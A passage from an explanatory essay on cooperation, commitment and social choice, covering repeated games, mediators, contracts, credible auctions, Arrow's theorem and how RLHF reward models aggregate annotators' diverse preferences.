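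Limits on a ruler's power can therefore benefit the ruler. A king whom no court can force to repay will find it hard to borrow, because lenders know he can default. North and Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), applied this argument to England after the revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament's control over public money and the independence of judges. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast took this as evidence that lenders now trusted the Crown to pay. England also needed to borrow more in those years to fight an expensive war, so greater trust may not explain all of the growth, but lenders still had to be willing to lend.

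### Repetition

If the same two parties expect to meet again, they can have reason to keep a promise even when nobody else enforces it. Suppose they play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone defector gets 3. After each round, they play another with probability *δ*, the continuation probability. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and defecting in every round after that.

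A player who always cooperates expects 2/(1 − *δ*) in total, because the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *δ* is 1/2 or more. Equivalently, the threat works if the parties expect at least one more round, because a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round.

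Game theorists have extended this reasoning in results called folk theorems. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states a version that covers many games. If every player prefers an outcome to a particular equilibrium of the game, and the continuation probability is high enough, repetition can sustain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player would still want to carry out its threats and promises when the time came.

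However, the players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would both defect in that round, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. They must also see each other's actions. Under grim trigger, one misread action ends cooperation for good, while a more forgiving strategy gives less protection against deliberate cheating. After a defection, both players would also gain by agreeing to resume cooperating, and a player who expects this has less reason to fear the punishment.

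Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation when a single betrayal can end the relationship. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim cannot retaliate, so adding more rounds does not help. A trading agent that could empty its counterparty's account in one transaction would pose the same problem. Repetition does not solve the problem of shifting power either, since Fearon's original model has no last period and war still breaks out in it.

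### Reputation

When partners change from round to round, a cheated player may never meet the cheat again. Other players can still punish the cheat if they can see enough of each new partner's history and everyone expects to play again, even if with different partners.

A record of only a player's past actions can be misleading. Suppose B has cheated someone, and C punishes B by defecting. If D meets C next and sees only that C defected, D may punish C. Expecting this, C would rather cooperate with B, and B goes unpunished. D can avoid the mistake if it also sees that C was facing B and what B had done before. Tewolde and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for records that include the histories of a partner's past partners. For simpler records they prove a weaker result, an equilibrium that may rest on threats the players would not want to carry out.

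Reputation also depends on names being hard to replace. A deployer can delete one agent and start another, so if traders trust newcomers at once, a cheat can take 3, register again and repeat the trick. Traders can distrust every newcomer, but that penalizes the honest ones too. A marketplace can reduce this harm by asking new agents for a deposit, or by attaching the record to the principal instead of the agent.

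### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan and makes decisions for any players who delegate to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, assume that the mediator reliably follows its plan but cannot force anyone to delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows the payoffs, with A's first.

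| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives A less than defecting does, and it gives A more if B also delegates. The same is true for B, so both can delegate without risk. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in several classes of games a mediator can also support outcomes from which no group of players would gain by deviating together.

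For the two manufacturers who failed to place a joint order, the mediator could be a broker that pays both deposits if both firms delegate to it and neither if only one does. The broker needs no money of its own and no power over firms that don't delegate. But it must know which firms have delegated, and those firms must be unable to act for themselves afterwards. They must also trust the broker to follow the plan.

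Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with the mediator in place. If B defects without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so A has no reason to change. Tewolde and colleagues point out that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under repetition, reputation and contracts. For example, a population of agents that all defect and reject every contract is in equilibrium. These remedies make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Still, the mediator makes the cooperative equilibrium easier to reach than repetition does, because a player who delegates risks nothing compared with defecting, while the first player to cooperate under repetition risks getting 0.

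### Contracts and side payments

A contract can change the payoffs. Suppose both players in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 1.5. A lone defector now gets 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator also gets 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. The contract requires an enforcer who can see who defected and make them pay.

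How the contract comes about also matters. Many economists believe, following Ronald Coase, that parties who can bargain freely and sign binding contracts will reach an efficient outcome. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a working paper published in 2005, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) tested this belief on a simple procedure in which each player, before playing a game, announces binding promises to pay the other if certain actions occur. The promises take effect without anyone having to accept them. Everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write, and courts enforce them perfectly.

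In their example, two people can each contribute to a public good. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. If each promises to pay the other 2.5 for contributing, then contributing is best for each, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2.

But one player, A, can do better by changing its promises. A offers to pay B 1.1 if B contributes while A does not, and also promises B 10 if A itself ever contributes. The second promise ensures that A won't contribute. B then contributes, because doing so yields −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 rather than 0, and A gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9. B could do the same to A. Each player can secure almost 3 by using promises to change what the other does, but full cooperation creates only 4 in total, so no set of promises that leads both to contribute can be an equilibrium.

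The result depends on the payoffs. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite earlier work by Ziss that also found the efficient outcome out of reach in certain Prisoner's Dilemmas. The standard version used above is exactly at the threshold. The same manoeuvre requires a payment of at least 1 out of the lone defector's 3, so it yields no more than the 2 from cooperation. Promises can therefore support cooperation as one equilibrium among several. If a lone defector got 3.1 instead of 3, the manoeuvre would yield more than cooperation, and cooperation would fail.

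Where free contracting fails, Jackson and Wilkie expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on the contracts people may offer, bonding agents or binding adjudication by a third party. One simple limit is that a contract takes effect only if both sides accept it. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem covers contracts of this kind, which players propose, vote on and then accept or reject. Designers who want an agent marketplace to support cooperation should therefore offer joint contracts and be wary of letting agents unilaterally attach payments to one another's actions.

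### Threats, and commitments that others cannot see clearly

The ability to bind oneself is useful for threats as well as promises, a point the economist Thomas Schelling developed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two agents are dividing a surplus of 1. If one can visibly bind itself to reject any share below 0.9, the other's best reply is to take 0.1. If both bind themselves to 0.9 at the same time, they get nothing. Better commitment tools could therefore cause some deals to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

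People can acquire such a commitment without planning it. Jackson and Morelli note in *The Reasons for Wars* (2009) that a bargainer may get a larger share if the other side knows a poor offer will make him angry enough to leave. States may also fight for a reputation. Fearon mentions the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam, which some scholars explain as attempts to avoid looking unwilling to fight. A small nation may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

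But a credible threat can also keep the peace. Suppose that in the two-period example A's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to only 0.5, and that A makes the demands. In the second period B would get 0.4 by fighting, so A demands 0.6 and leaves B with 0.4. B expects at most 1.4 from peace, so it attacks in the first period to get 1.5. If B could bind itself to fight over any demand above 0.4, A would settle for 0.4, because it would get no more by fighting. B could then get up to 1.6 from peace and would not attack. Fearon observes that the declining side's inability to commit to this threat contributes to the war, as does the rising side's inability to promise restraint.

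Commitments of both kinds may lose their effect if others observe them imperfectly. Bagwell (1995) proved a version of this in *Commitment and Observability in Games*. Suppose a supplier chooses careful or careless work, and a client then places a large or small order. The supplier gets 3 from a large order and 0 from a small one, plus 1 for working carelessly. The client wants a large order if the work is careful and a small one if it is careless. When the client can inspect the work perfectly before ordering, the supplier works carefully and gets 3, since careless work would bring only 1.

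Now suppose the inspection gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the client were certain that the supplier works carefully, it would treat a bad report as a mistake and place the large order anyway. The supplier could then work carelessly and get 4. So there is no equilibrium in which the supplier always works carefully, however small the error. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is careless work and a small order, as if there were no inspection.

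Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion is much weaker if the players may randomise. Suppose careful work gives the client 3 from a large order and 2 from a small one, while careless work gives it 0 from a large order and 1 from a small one. In one equilibrium, the supplier then works carefully 99% of the time and the client ignores about two-thirds of bad reports. The supplier gets about 2.99, almost as much as with perfect inspection. Bagwell's result is better read as a warning that a client must keep reacting to bad reports even when it thinks they are probably errors.

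### Binding the designer

Mediators, contracts and auctions all rely on someone to carry out the rules. The revelation principle also assumes that whoever runs a mechanism follows its published rules, but that person or firm may have reasons to cheat.

Suppose two bidders offer 100 and 60 in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The auction is strategy-proof as long as the auctioneer is honest. But an auctioneer who tells the winner that the other bid was 99 collects 99 instead of 60, and the winner cannot tell. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect from its own observations. They studied auctions of a single object that maximise the seller's expected revenue when each bidder's value is private and independent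 of the others'. Under some further assumptions, no such auction can have all three of these properties: being credible, being strategy-proof and using only one round of sealed bids.

A seller therefore has to give something up. In a sealed first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer cannot lie to it about the price, but bidders have a reason to bid less than their values. An ascending auction is credible and strategy-proof but takes many rounds. The auctioneer can still invent a rival to push the price up, but the last real bidder may then drop out. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and bidding starts at the best reserve price of 1/2, the risk of losing that bidder outweighs the expected gain.

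A marketplace operator that sees all the bids can do the same. In the earlier VCG example, where the buyer reported 0.7 and the seller 0.3, an honest operator had to supply 0.4. An operator that tells the buyer the seller reported 0.69, and tells the seller the buyer reported 0.31, makes 0.38 instead. Traders who suspect this will stop reporting truthfully, and truthful reporting was the designer's reason for choosing the mechanism.

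A fixed price avoids this kind of fraud, because both traders know the price before they accept. That strengthens the case for fixed prices in one-off deals between strangers. The operator of a more complex mechanism could publish all the bids afterwards, but this would reveal reservation prices that the traders wanted to keep private. The operator could instead submit to an audit by someone the traders trust, or run the mechanism in code they can inspect.

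Jackson and Wilkie warn that players who can promise one another payments outside a mechanism effectively change its rules, and that this can make an efficient game inefficient. Most work on mechanism design treats the rules as fixed once the designer has chosen them. A marketplace operator cannot assume that a mechanism will keep its properties if the agents in it can also write contracts elsewhere.

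### Do information and commitment explain every failure?

Fearon argues that only private information and commitment problems keep rational states from a settlement they would both prefer to war. If he is right, a designer who solved both problems would remove every obstacle to such a settlement.

There is good evidence that commitment problems explain some failures to cooperate that private information does not. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell argues that uncertainty explains such long wars poorly, since after a few years each side has a fair idea of the other's strength and resolve. He also points to Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If private information were the only obstacle, learning more should have led to a settlement. Jackson and Morelli infer that wars caused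 by private information should end once fighting has revealed each side's strength, while wars caused by commitment problems can last until one side wins or the losses become unbearable.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing models of commitment problems did not explain how fighting resolves them. In the two-period example, war resolves the problem only because the model assumes that the winner keeps the prize for good. A full theory would have to explain why, after an inconclusive year of fighting, two sides can trust an agreement that they could not trust before.

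Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another. Powell uses the lottery argument described in the first section to treat such stakes as a commitment problem. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which two firms should prefer to an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same in both. His argument also covers states that enjoy gambling, because a lottery offers them the same risk as a war without the destruction.

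Another challenge comes from leaders whose interests differ from their country's. Suppose a prize is worth 1, each country would win a war with probability 1/2, and a war costs each country 0.1. One country's leader keeps 20% of what it wins in war but only 10% of what it gains by treaty, and bears none of the cost of war. A war is therefore worth 0.1 to him, and an even split is worth 0.05. He would refuse any treaty that gave his country less than the whole prize, and the other country would rather fight than agree to that. Jackson and Morelli count this as a separate cause of war among rational actors, since the leader is choosing what is best for himself.

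The disagreement with Fearon is partly about definitions. His claim concerns states that act as single rational agents, and he set aside leaders who profit from wars whose harm falls on others. Arguably, the leader in the example also has a commitment problem with his own citizens, who would pay him 0.06 to accept an even split if he could bind himself to do so. The distinction is still useful to designers of AI agents, because the cause lies in the relationship between an agent and its own principal. A purchasing agent that is rewarded for large discounts and not penalized when talks fail will hold out for too much, and better contracts between its firm and the seller would not correct this.

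Fearon's claim is harder to defend when information is complete and binding agreements are available. In Jackson and Wilkie's public-good example, both conditions hold and the players still fail to cooperate. One can answer that they would have cooperated if they could have bound themselves earlier, before choosing which payments to promise. But this preserves the claim only by calling every remaining failure a commitment problem. Powell warns against using the term as a catch-all. He thinks it is useful only if a few specific mechanisms, such as rapid shifts in power, explain many cases.

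He describes one mechanism that does not depend on a shift in power. A state that has to pay for a large army every year to deter an attack may prefer to fight one war that removes the threat, if that costs less in the long run. A binding agreement to disarm would save both sides the expense, so this is still a commitment problem in the broad sense.

Coordination failures fit the claim least well. Two stag hunters who both hunt hares have no relevant secrets and would have no reason to break a promise to hunt the stag, but neither gains by switching alone. Powell thinks such bad equilibria explain war poorly unless a theory shows why the parties end up in one, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that a few states could not escape one by talking. That is persuasive for two governments with embassies, but less so for thousands of software agents that have never met and may not share a language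 for making plans. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four remedies, so agents in a marketplace may still need to be told which equilibrium to play even after its information and commitment problems are solved.

Another difficulty arises when there are more than two parties. Suppose three parties divide a prize worth 1, and any two of them can impose a split. If A and B agree on half each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A can then offer C 0.5 and keep the other half. Whatever the split, two of the parties could both do better by making a new agreement. Jackson and Morelli treat this as a separate cause of war, even in conflicts that appear to have only two sides. Israelis and Palestinians, for example, each consist of many constituencies, so one majority can overturn a settlement that suits another. A lasting contract between any two parties would end the cycle, but before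 they signed it, the third would always have a reason to offer one of them something better.

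## What theory proves about combining preferences

Social choice theory studies how to turn many individuals' preferences into one decision or ranking, as when three parties divide a prize by majority. Economists call a procedure for doing this a social choice rule.

AI raises the problem in two forms. In the first, one system serves many people, and its developer must decide how it behaves when they disagree. The voters may be the annotators who compare a model's answers, the users, or everyone whom the system affects. In the second, many agents must choose a shared rule or action, such as how long a marketplace holds a payment before releasing it. The agents cast the votes, but each acts for a principal, so the preferences that matter are the principals'. A developer can impose the rule it picks and can give different users different answers. Agents in a marketplace all get the same outcome,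 and the losers need a reason to abide by it.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three voters rank three options.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. To get A, for example, they can hold the vote between B and C first and then put the winner, B, against A.

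Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of voters into one social ranking of three or more options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sets out his conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. The social ranking must be complete and transitive, so it cannot contain a cycle. If everyone prefers A to B, the social ranking must put A above B (unanimity). The social ranking of A and B must depend only on how each voter ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that one voter's every preference becomes the social preference, whatever the others want.

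The proof uses the three-voter cycle. A group is decisive if the social ranking follows it whenever its members agree on a pair of options, whatever everyone else wants. By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. Suppose the smallest decisive group has at least two members. Split it in two, and let the first part rank A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and everyone else C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so B ranks above C socially. If B also ranks above A, the second part prevails on A and B against everyone else. If not, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so the first part prevails on A and C against everyone else.

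A group that prevails on one pair prevails on all of them. Suppose the first part can put A above C. Let its members rank A, C, B, and let everybody else put C above both A and B. The combined ranking then puts A above C, and by unanimity it puts C above B, so it puts A above B however the others rank those two. By independence, the same holds wherever the voters place C. Repeating the step covers the remaining pairs. A smaller group is therefore decisive, which contradicts the starting assumption. So the smallest decisive group has one member, who is the dictator.

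Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual way to avoid dictators and vetoes is to give up independence. This allows many reasonable rules, but they can give different results, as in an example where 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Three voting rules, all with serious defenders, each choose a different winner here. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which is A's win over B, so B comes first.

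### Why collective choice depends on private information

Arrow's theorem assumes the voters' rankings are known, but only the voters know what they want, so a rule must rely on what they report. Suppose a rule picks a single winner for every possible combination of rankings, and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then it is dictatorial: it always picks one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win.

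To see why, suppose one voter changes her ballot and the winner changes from A to C. Her first ballot must rank A above C, because otherwise someone with those preferences would gain by submitting the second. For the same reason, the second ballot must rank C above A. So changing one ballot can change the winner from A to C only if it reverses that voter's ranking of the two. This is close to Arrow's independence condition, and a similar argument then shows that the rule must have a dictator.

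The revelation principle extends the result to more elaborate procedures, such as several rounds of voting, if each voter has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Preferences therefore pose the same problem as a buyer's and a seller's reservation prices. Even a rule that would choose well given everyone's true preferences has to rely on what people report, and they may gain by misreporting.

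### Ways out and what they cost

Both theorems require a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. A good rule exists when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Suppose three firms want a marketplace to hold payments for 2, 5 and 9 hours. The median, 5, beats any other number in a majority vote. The firm that wants 9 hours cannot raise the median by reporting 20, and reporting 3 would lower it to 3, which is worse for that firm. If the marketplace used the average, the same firm could report 20 and get the 9 hours it wants.

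Single-peaked preferences rule out the three-voter cycle. In that cycle, each option comes last on one ballot, but voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle of three options last. Many choices can't be placed on a single line, though, such as two answers to a medical question that may differ in caution, detail and tone.

Another way out is to use more than rankings, which cannot distinguish a mild preference from a desperate one. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how strengths of preference could be combined. If every individual, and society as a whole, judges risky prospects by their expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is because a lottery's expected utility is an average over its outcomes, for each person and for society, and only a linear formula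 preserves averages. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, though. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, so someone has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's. People who expect their strength of feeling to count also have a reason to exaggerate it.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments can remove the incentive to misreport preferences, but they favour richer voters. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) also consider payments often impractical for people who label training data. Grassi's payment scheme assumes a planner who already has an objective for the whole system, but when people disagree about how a system should behave, they disagree about that objective. Grassi leaves aside whether the objective reflects human values.

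A rule can also randomise. If it draws one voter at random and adopts her favourite, nobody can gain by lying and everyone has the same chance of being drawn. But it never picks an option that is everyone's second choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a less crude rule, the maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. In the three-voter cycle, each option gets one-third. If one option beats every other head to head, it gets all the probability. Voters can still gain by lying under this rule. Randomising suits a language model, which already varies its answers, better than it suits a one-off decision that binds everybody.

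Finally, a designer may accept some manipulation. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that somebody can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often. To gain, a voter needs a good guess about the other ballots, and her own must be close to decisive. This is rare when thousands of people vote separately. Software agents may find manipulation easier, since they can search past votes, compute their best ballot and coordinate with one another.

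### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers already use a voting rule when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The standard fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that annotators choose answer *x* over answer *y* with probability *σ*(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where *r* is the score and *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*). This model treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If annotators actually want different things, the fit combines their preferences into a single score for each answer.

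Suppose five annotators judge three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. But B has 7 Borda points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits a reward model to them, the scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Under the fitted model, the chance that an annotator prefers B to A is 58%, although only 40% of them do.

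This happens because the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its actual one. B wins 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%. B has the highest rate despite its loss to A because it wins every comparison with C. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores follow the same order as the actual win rates, which are the Borda points divided by ten.

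Whether this is a mistake depends on what the annotators would gain. No annotator ranks B last, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, which critics consider bland, over divisive ones.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions she received. They prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count across all hidden contexts. This ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Otherwise the two can differ.

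In one example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose a paragraph about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Including the paragraph raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so training removes it.

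Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a data set in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement, without labels to distinguish them, preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness judgements. The researchers then estimated a range of possible scores for each answer and compared answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The test supports the claim that pooling conflicting judgements can do harm, but it measured only reward models, not chatbots trained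 with them.

Small technical choices can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace each set of judgements with the majority's choice. This turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A would then come first in the five-annotator example. Changing the set of candidate answers can also change the winner. If C were missing, A would win. A would also win if the candidates included four near-identical phrasings of it instead of one, because each phrasing gives B another opponent to which it usually loses. Language models often produce such near-duplicates. Giving each less weight can make the scores stable, but someone must first decide which answers count as similar.

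Real reward models also cannot score each answer independently, because one formula has to cover every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The voting analogy is therefore imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless related answers and changes as developers collect more data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some proposed links between training methods and voting rules still rest on preprints.

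### How far training can fall short of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far preference training can fall short of the best achievable average utility. In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every answer and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter *β* sets how reliably users choose the answer they like better. At *β* = 5, a user who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

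Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose *β* is 5, and 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When users compare A with another answer, the minority nearly always picks A, while the majority leans only slightly towards the other answer because the two differ little in value to them. These effects almost cancel out, and a tiny adjustment to the shares makes A win exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also win half of theirs, so if each user makes only one comparison, no amount of data reveals which answer is A. Yet A's average value to users is 0.2, compared with only 0.08 for each of the others.

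Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (*β*/2)(1 + *e*^−*β*)/(1 − *e*^−*β*), which is about 2.5 at *β* = 5. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this, or about 6.4. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lower figure. It uses no scores and trains the model to give answers that users would choose at least half the time over those of any rival model. With a fixed set of answers and no other constraint, this produces the maximal lottery.

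Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the one they started with. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. The proof uses an example in which most comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. A tiny minority loves answer B, so B does slightly better against C than answer A does and gets a higher score. Training cannot move the model to C, so it moves the model to B, although A is far better for nearly everyone. The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without such a mismatch.

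*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares each person's welfare under RLHF with their welfare under the policy that maximises total welfare. Some people are better off under RLHF, even though average welfare is lower. In the college example, leaving out the paragraph on grants makes high-income students slightly better off and low-income students worse off.

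A model that can tell users apart can give them different answers. Suppose half the users want one answer and half want another. No single answer or lottery can satisfy more than half of them on average, but a model that recognises the groups can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a training method that achieves the optimal bound of Gölz and colleagues for many overlapping groups at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Someone has to choose the groups beforehand, and the method cannot help agents that must share one outcome.

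Asking people for more information may also help. If half the population prefers one answer and half prefers another, one comparison per person cannot show whether people are nearly indifferent or strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the full distribution of preferences if those preferences have a simple enough structure.

### Annotators who vote strategically

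All these results assume honest comparisons, but annotators can gain by lying. In the five-annotator example, suppose one of the three who prefer A claims to rank the answers A, C, B. B then loses a point and ties with A at 6. If two of the three do this, A wins with 6 points against 5 for B and 4 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning gives annotators an incentive to lie because it follows the Borda count.

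Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two recent methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences are not strategy-proof either. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of annotators. They treat the training method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one annotator or always choose between the same two options. Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to all of them. A method that follows one annotator picks her favourite,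 which is worth 0.1 on average. Choosing the annotator at random does no better. A method limited to two options may miss every good answer.

The proposed remedy resembles the median rule for payment times. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer, then uses the median weights with a cautious allowance for error. It is approximately strategy-proof, and with enough annotators and data it approaches the best policy. But it assumes that utilities are linear in known features and that the model can vary each feature independently. A model that can be more detailed only by being less cautious would violate the second assumption.

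The practical risk depends on who gives the feedback. A contractor who labels answers for an hourly wage has little reason to lie, but a company that wants a model to recommend its products has more reason to do so.

### Are votes the right input, and who should cast them?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to choose their aggregation rule deliberately, because they will be using some rule in any case. They expect the resulting system to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to be more accurate on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. A careless choice could leave some groups badly represented and create conflict between them, or between the AI systems that act for them. The proofs about Borda and distortion support the first step of this argument by showing that a routine fitting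 procedure can determine whose wishes prevail, but they don't show which rule people would accept.

Some critics object to using preferences at all. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ordering mixes what people value with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who scrolls through a feed for hours may appear to want more of it, for example. Orderings also leave out people's reasons, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in a more structured way, but they concede that this work is still mostly theoretical. Their objection applies most strongly to data on what people click, and less to judgments from annotators who have time to think, though these annotators may still give no reasons. People who have reflected carefully on their values can still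 rank them differently, and Arrow's theorem would apply to those rankings too.

A rule also cannot determine who is entitled to vote. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone a system affects. Developers can rarely ask them all, so they might draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint delegates. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. In practice, developers have mostly recruited annotators through online labour platforms.

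Political theorists call the question of who gets a vote the boundary problem. The first electorate can't be chosen by vote, because that vote would already need an electorate. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, separates the power to decide from the authority to do so, and notes that an incentive-compatible rule can still exclude people whom the decision affects. Under such a rule, agents in a marketplace might vote honestly to pass a cost on to people who have no agent there. Farzulla would weight each person's consent by their stake in the decision, but then the dispute would be over how to measure stakes.

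### One party with many votes

A clear rule about who may vote doesn't help if one party can vote many times. In false-name manipulation, a single party takes part under several identities. Suppose five firms vote through their agents, and three prefer A and two prefer B. If one of the firms that prefer B registers two more agents, B wins by 4 to 3.

Strategy-proof rules stop a voter from gaining by changing a single ballot, but they don't stop it from gaining by adding voters. If three firms want payment times of 2, 5 and 9 hours and the marketplace chooses the median, the third firm can't gain by misreporting its ideal. But it can raise the median from 5 to 9 by adding two agents that also report 9. If the marketplace instead uses the report of an agent drawn at random, adding those two agents raises the firm's chance of getting its preferred time from 1/3 to 3/5.

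Changing how votes are counted cannot by itself solve the problem of false names. Suppose a rule for choosing between A and B treats the two options alike and all identities alike. If each side has the same number of votes, each option must have an even chance. If adding votes for A raised its chance, a supporter of A would gain by inventing them, so a rule that is safe from false names must not let extra votes raise it. A genuine majority for A therefore can never have better than an even chance either, because its votes look the same as invented ones.

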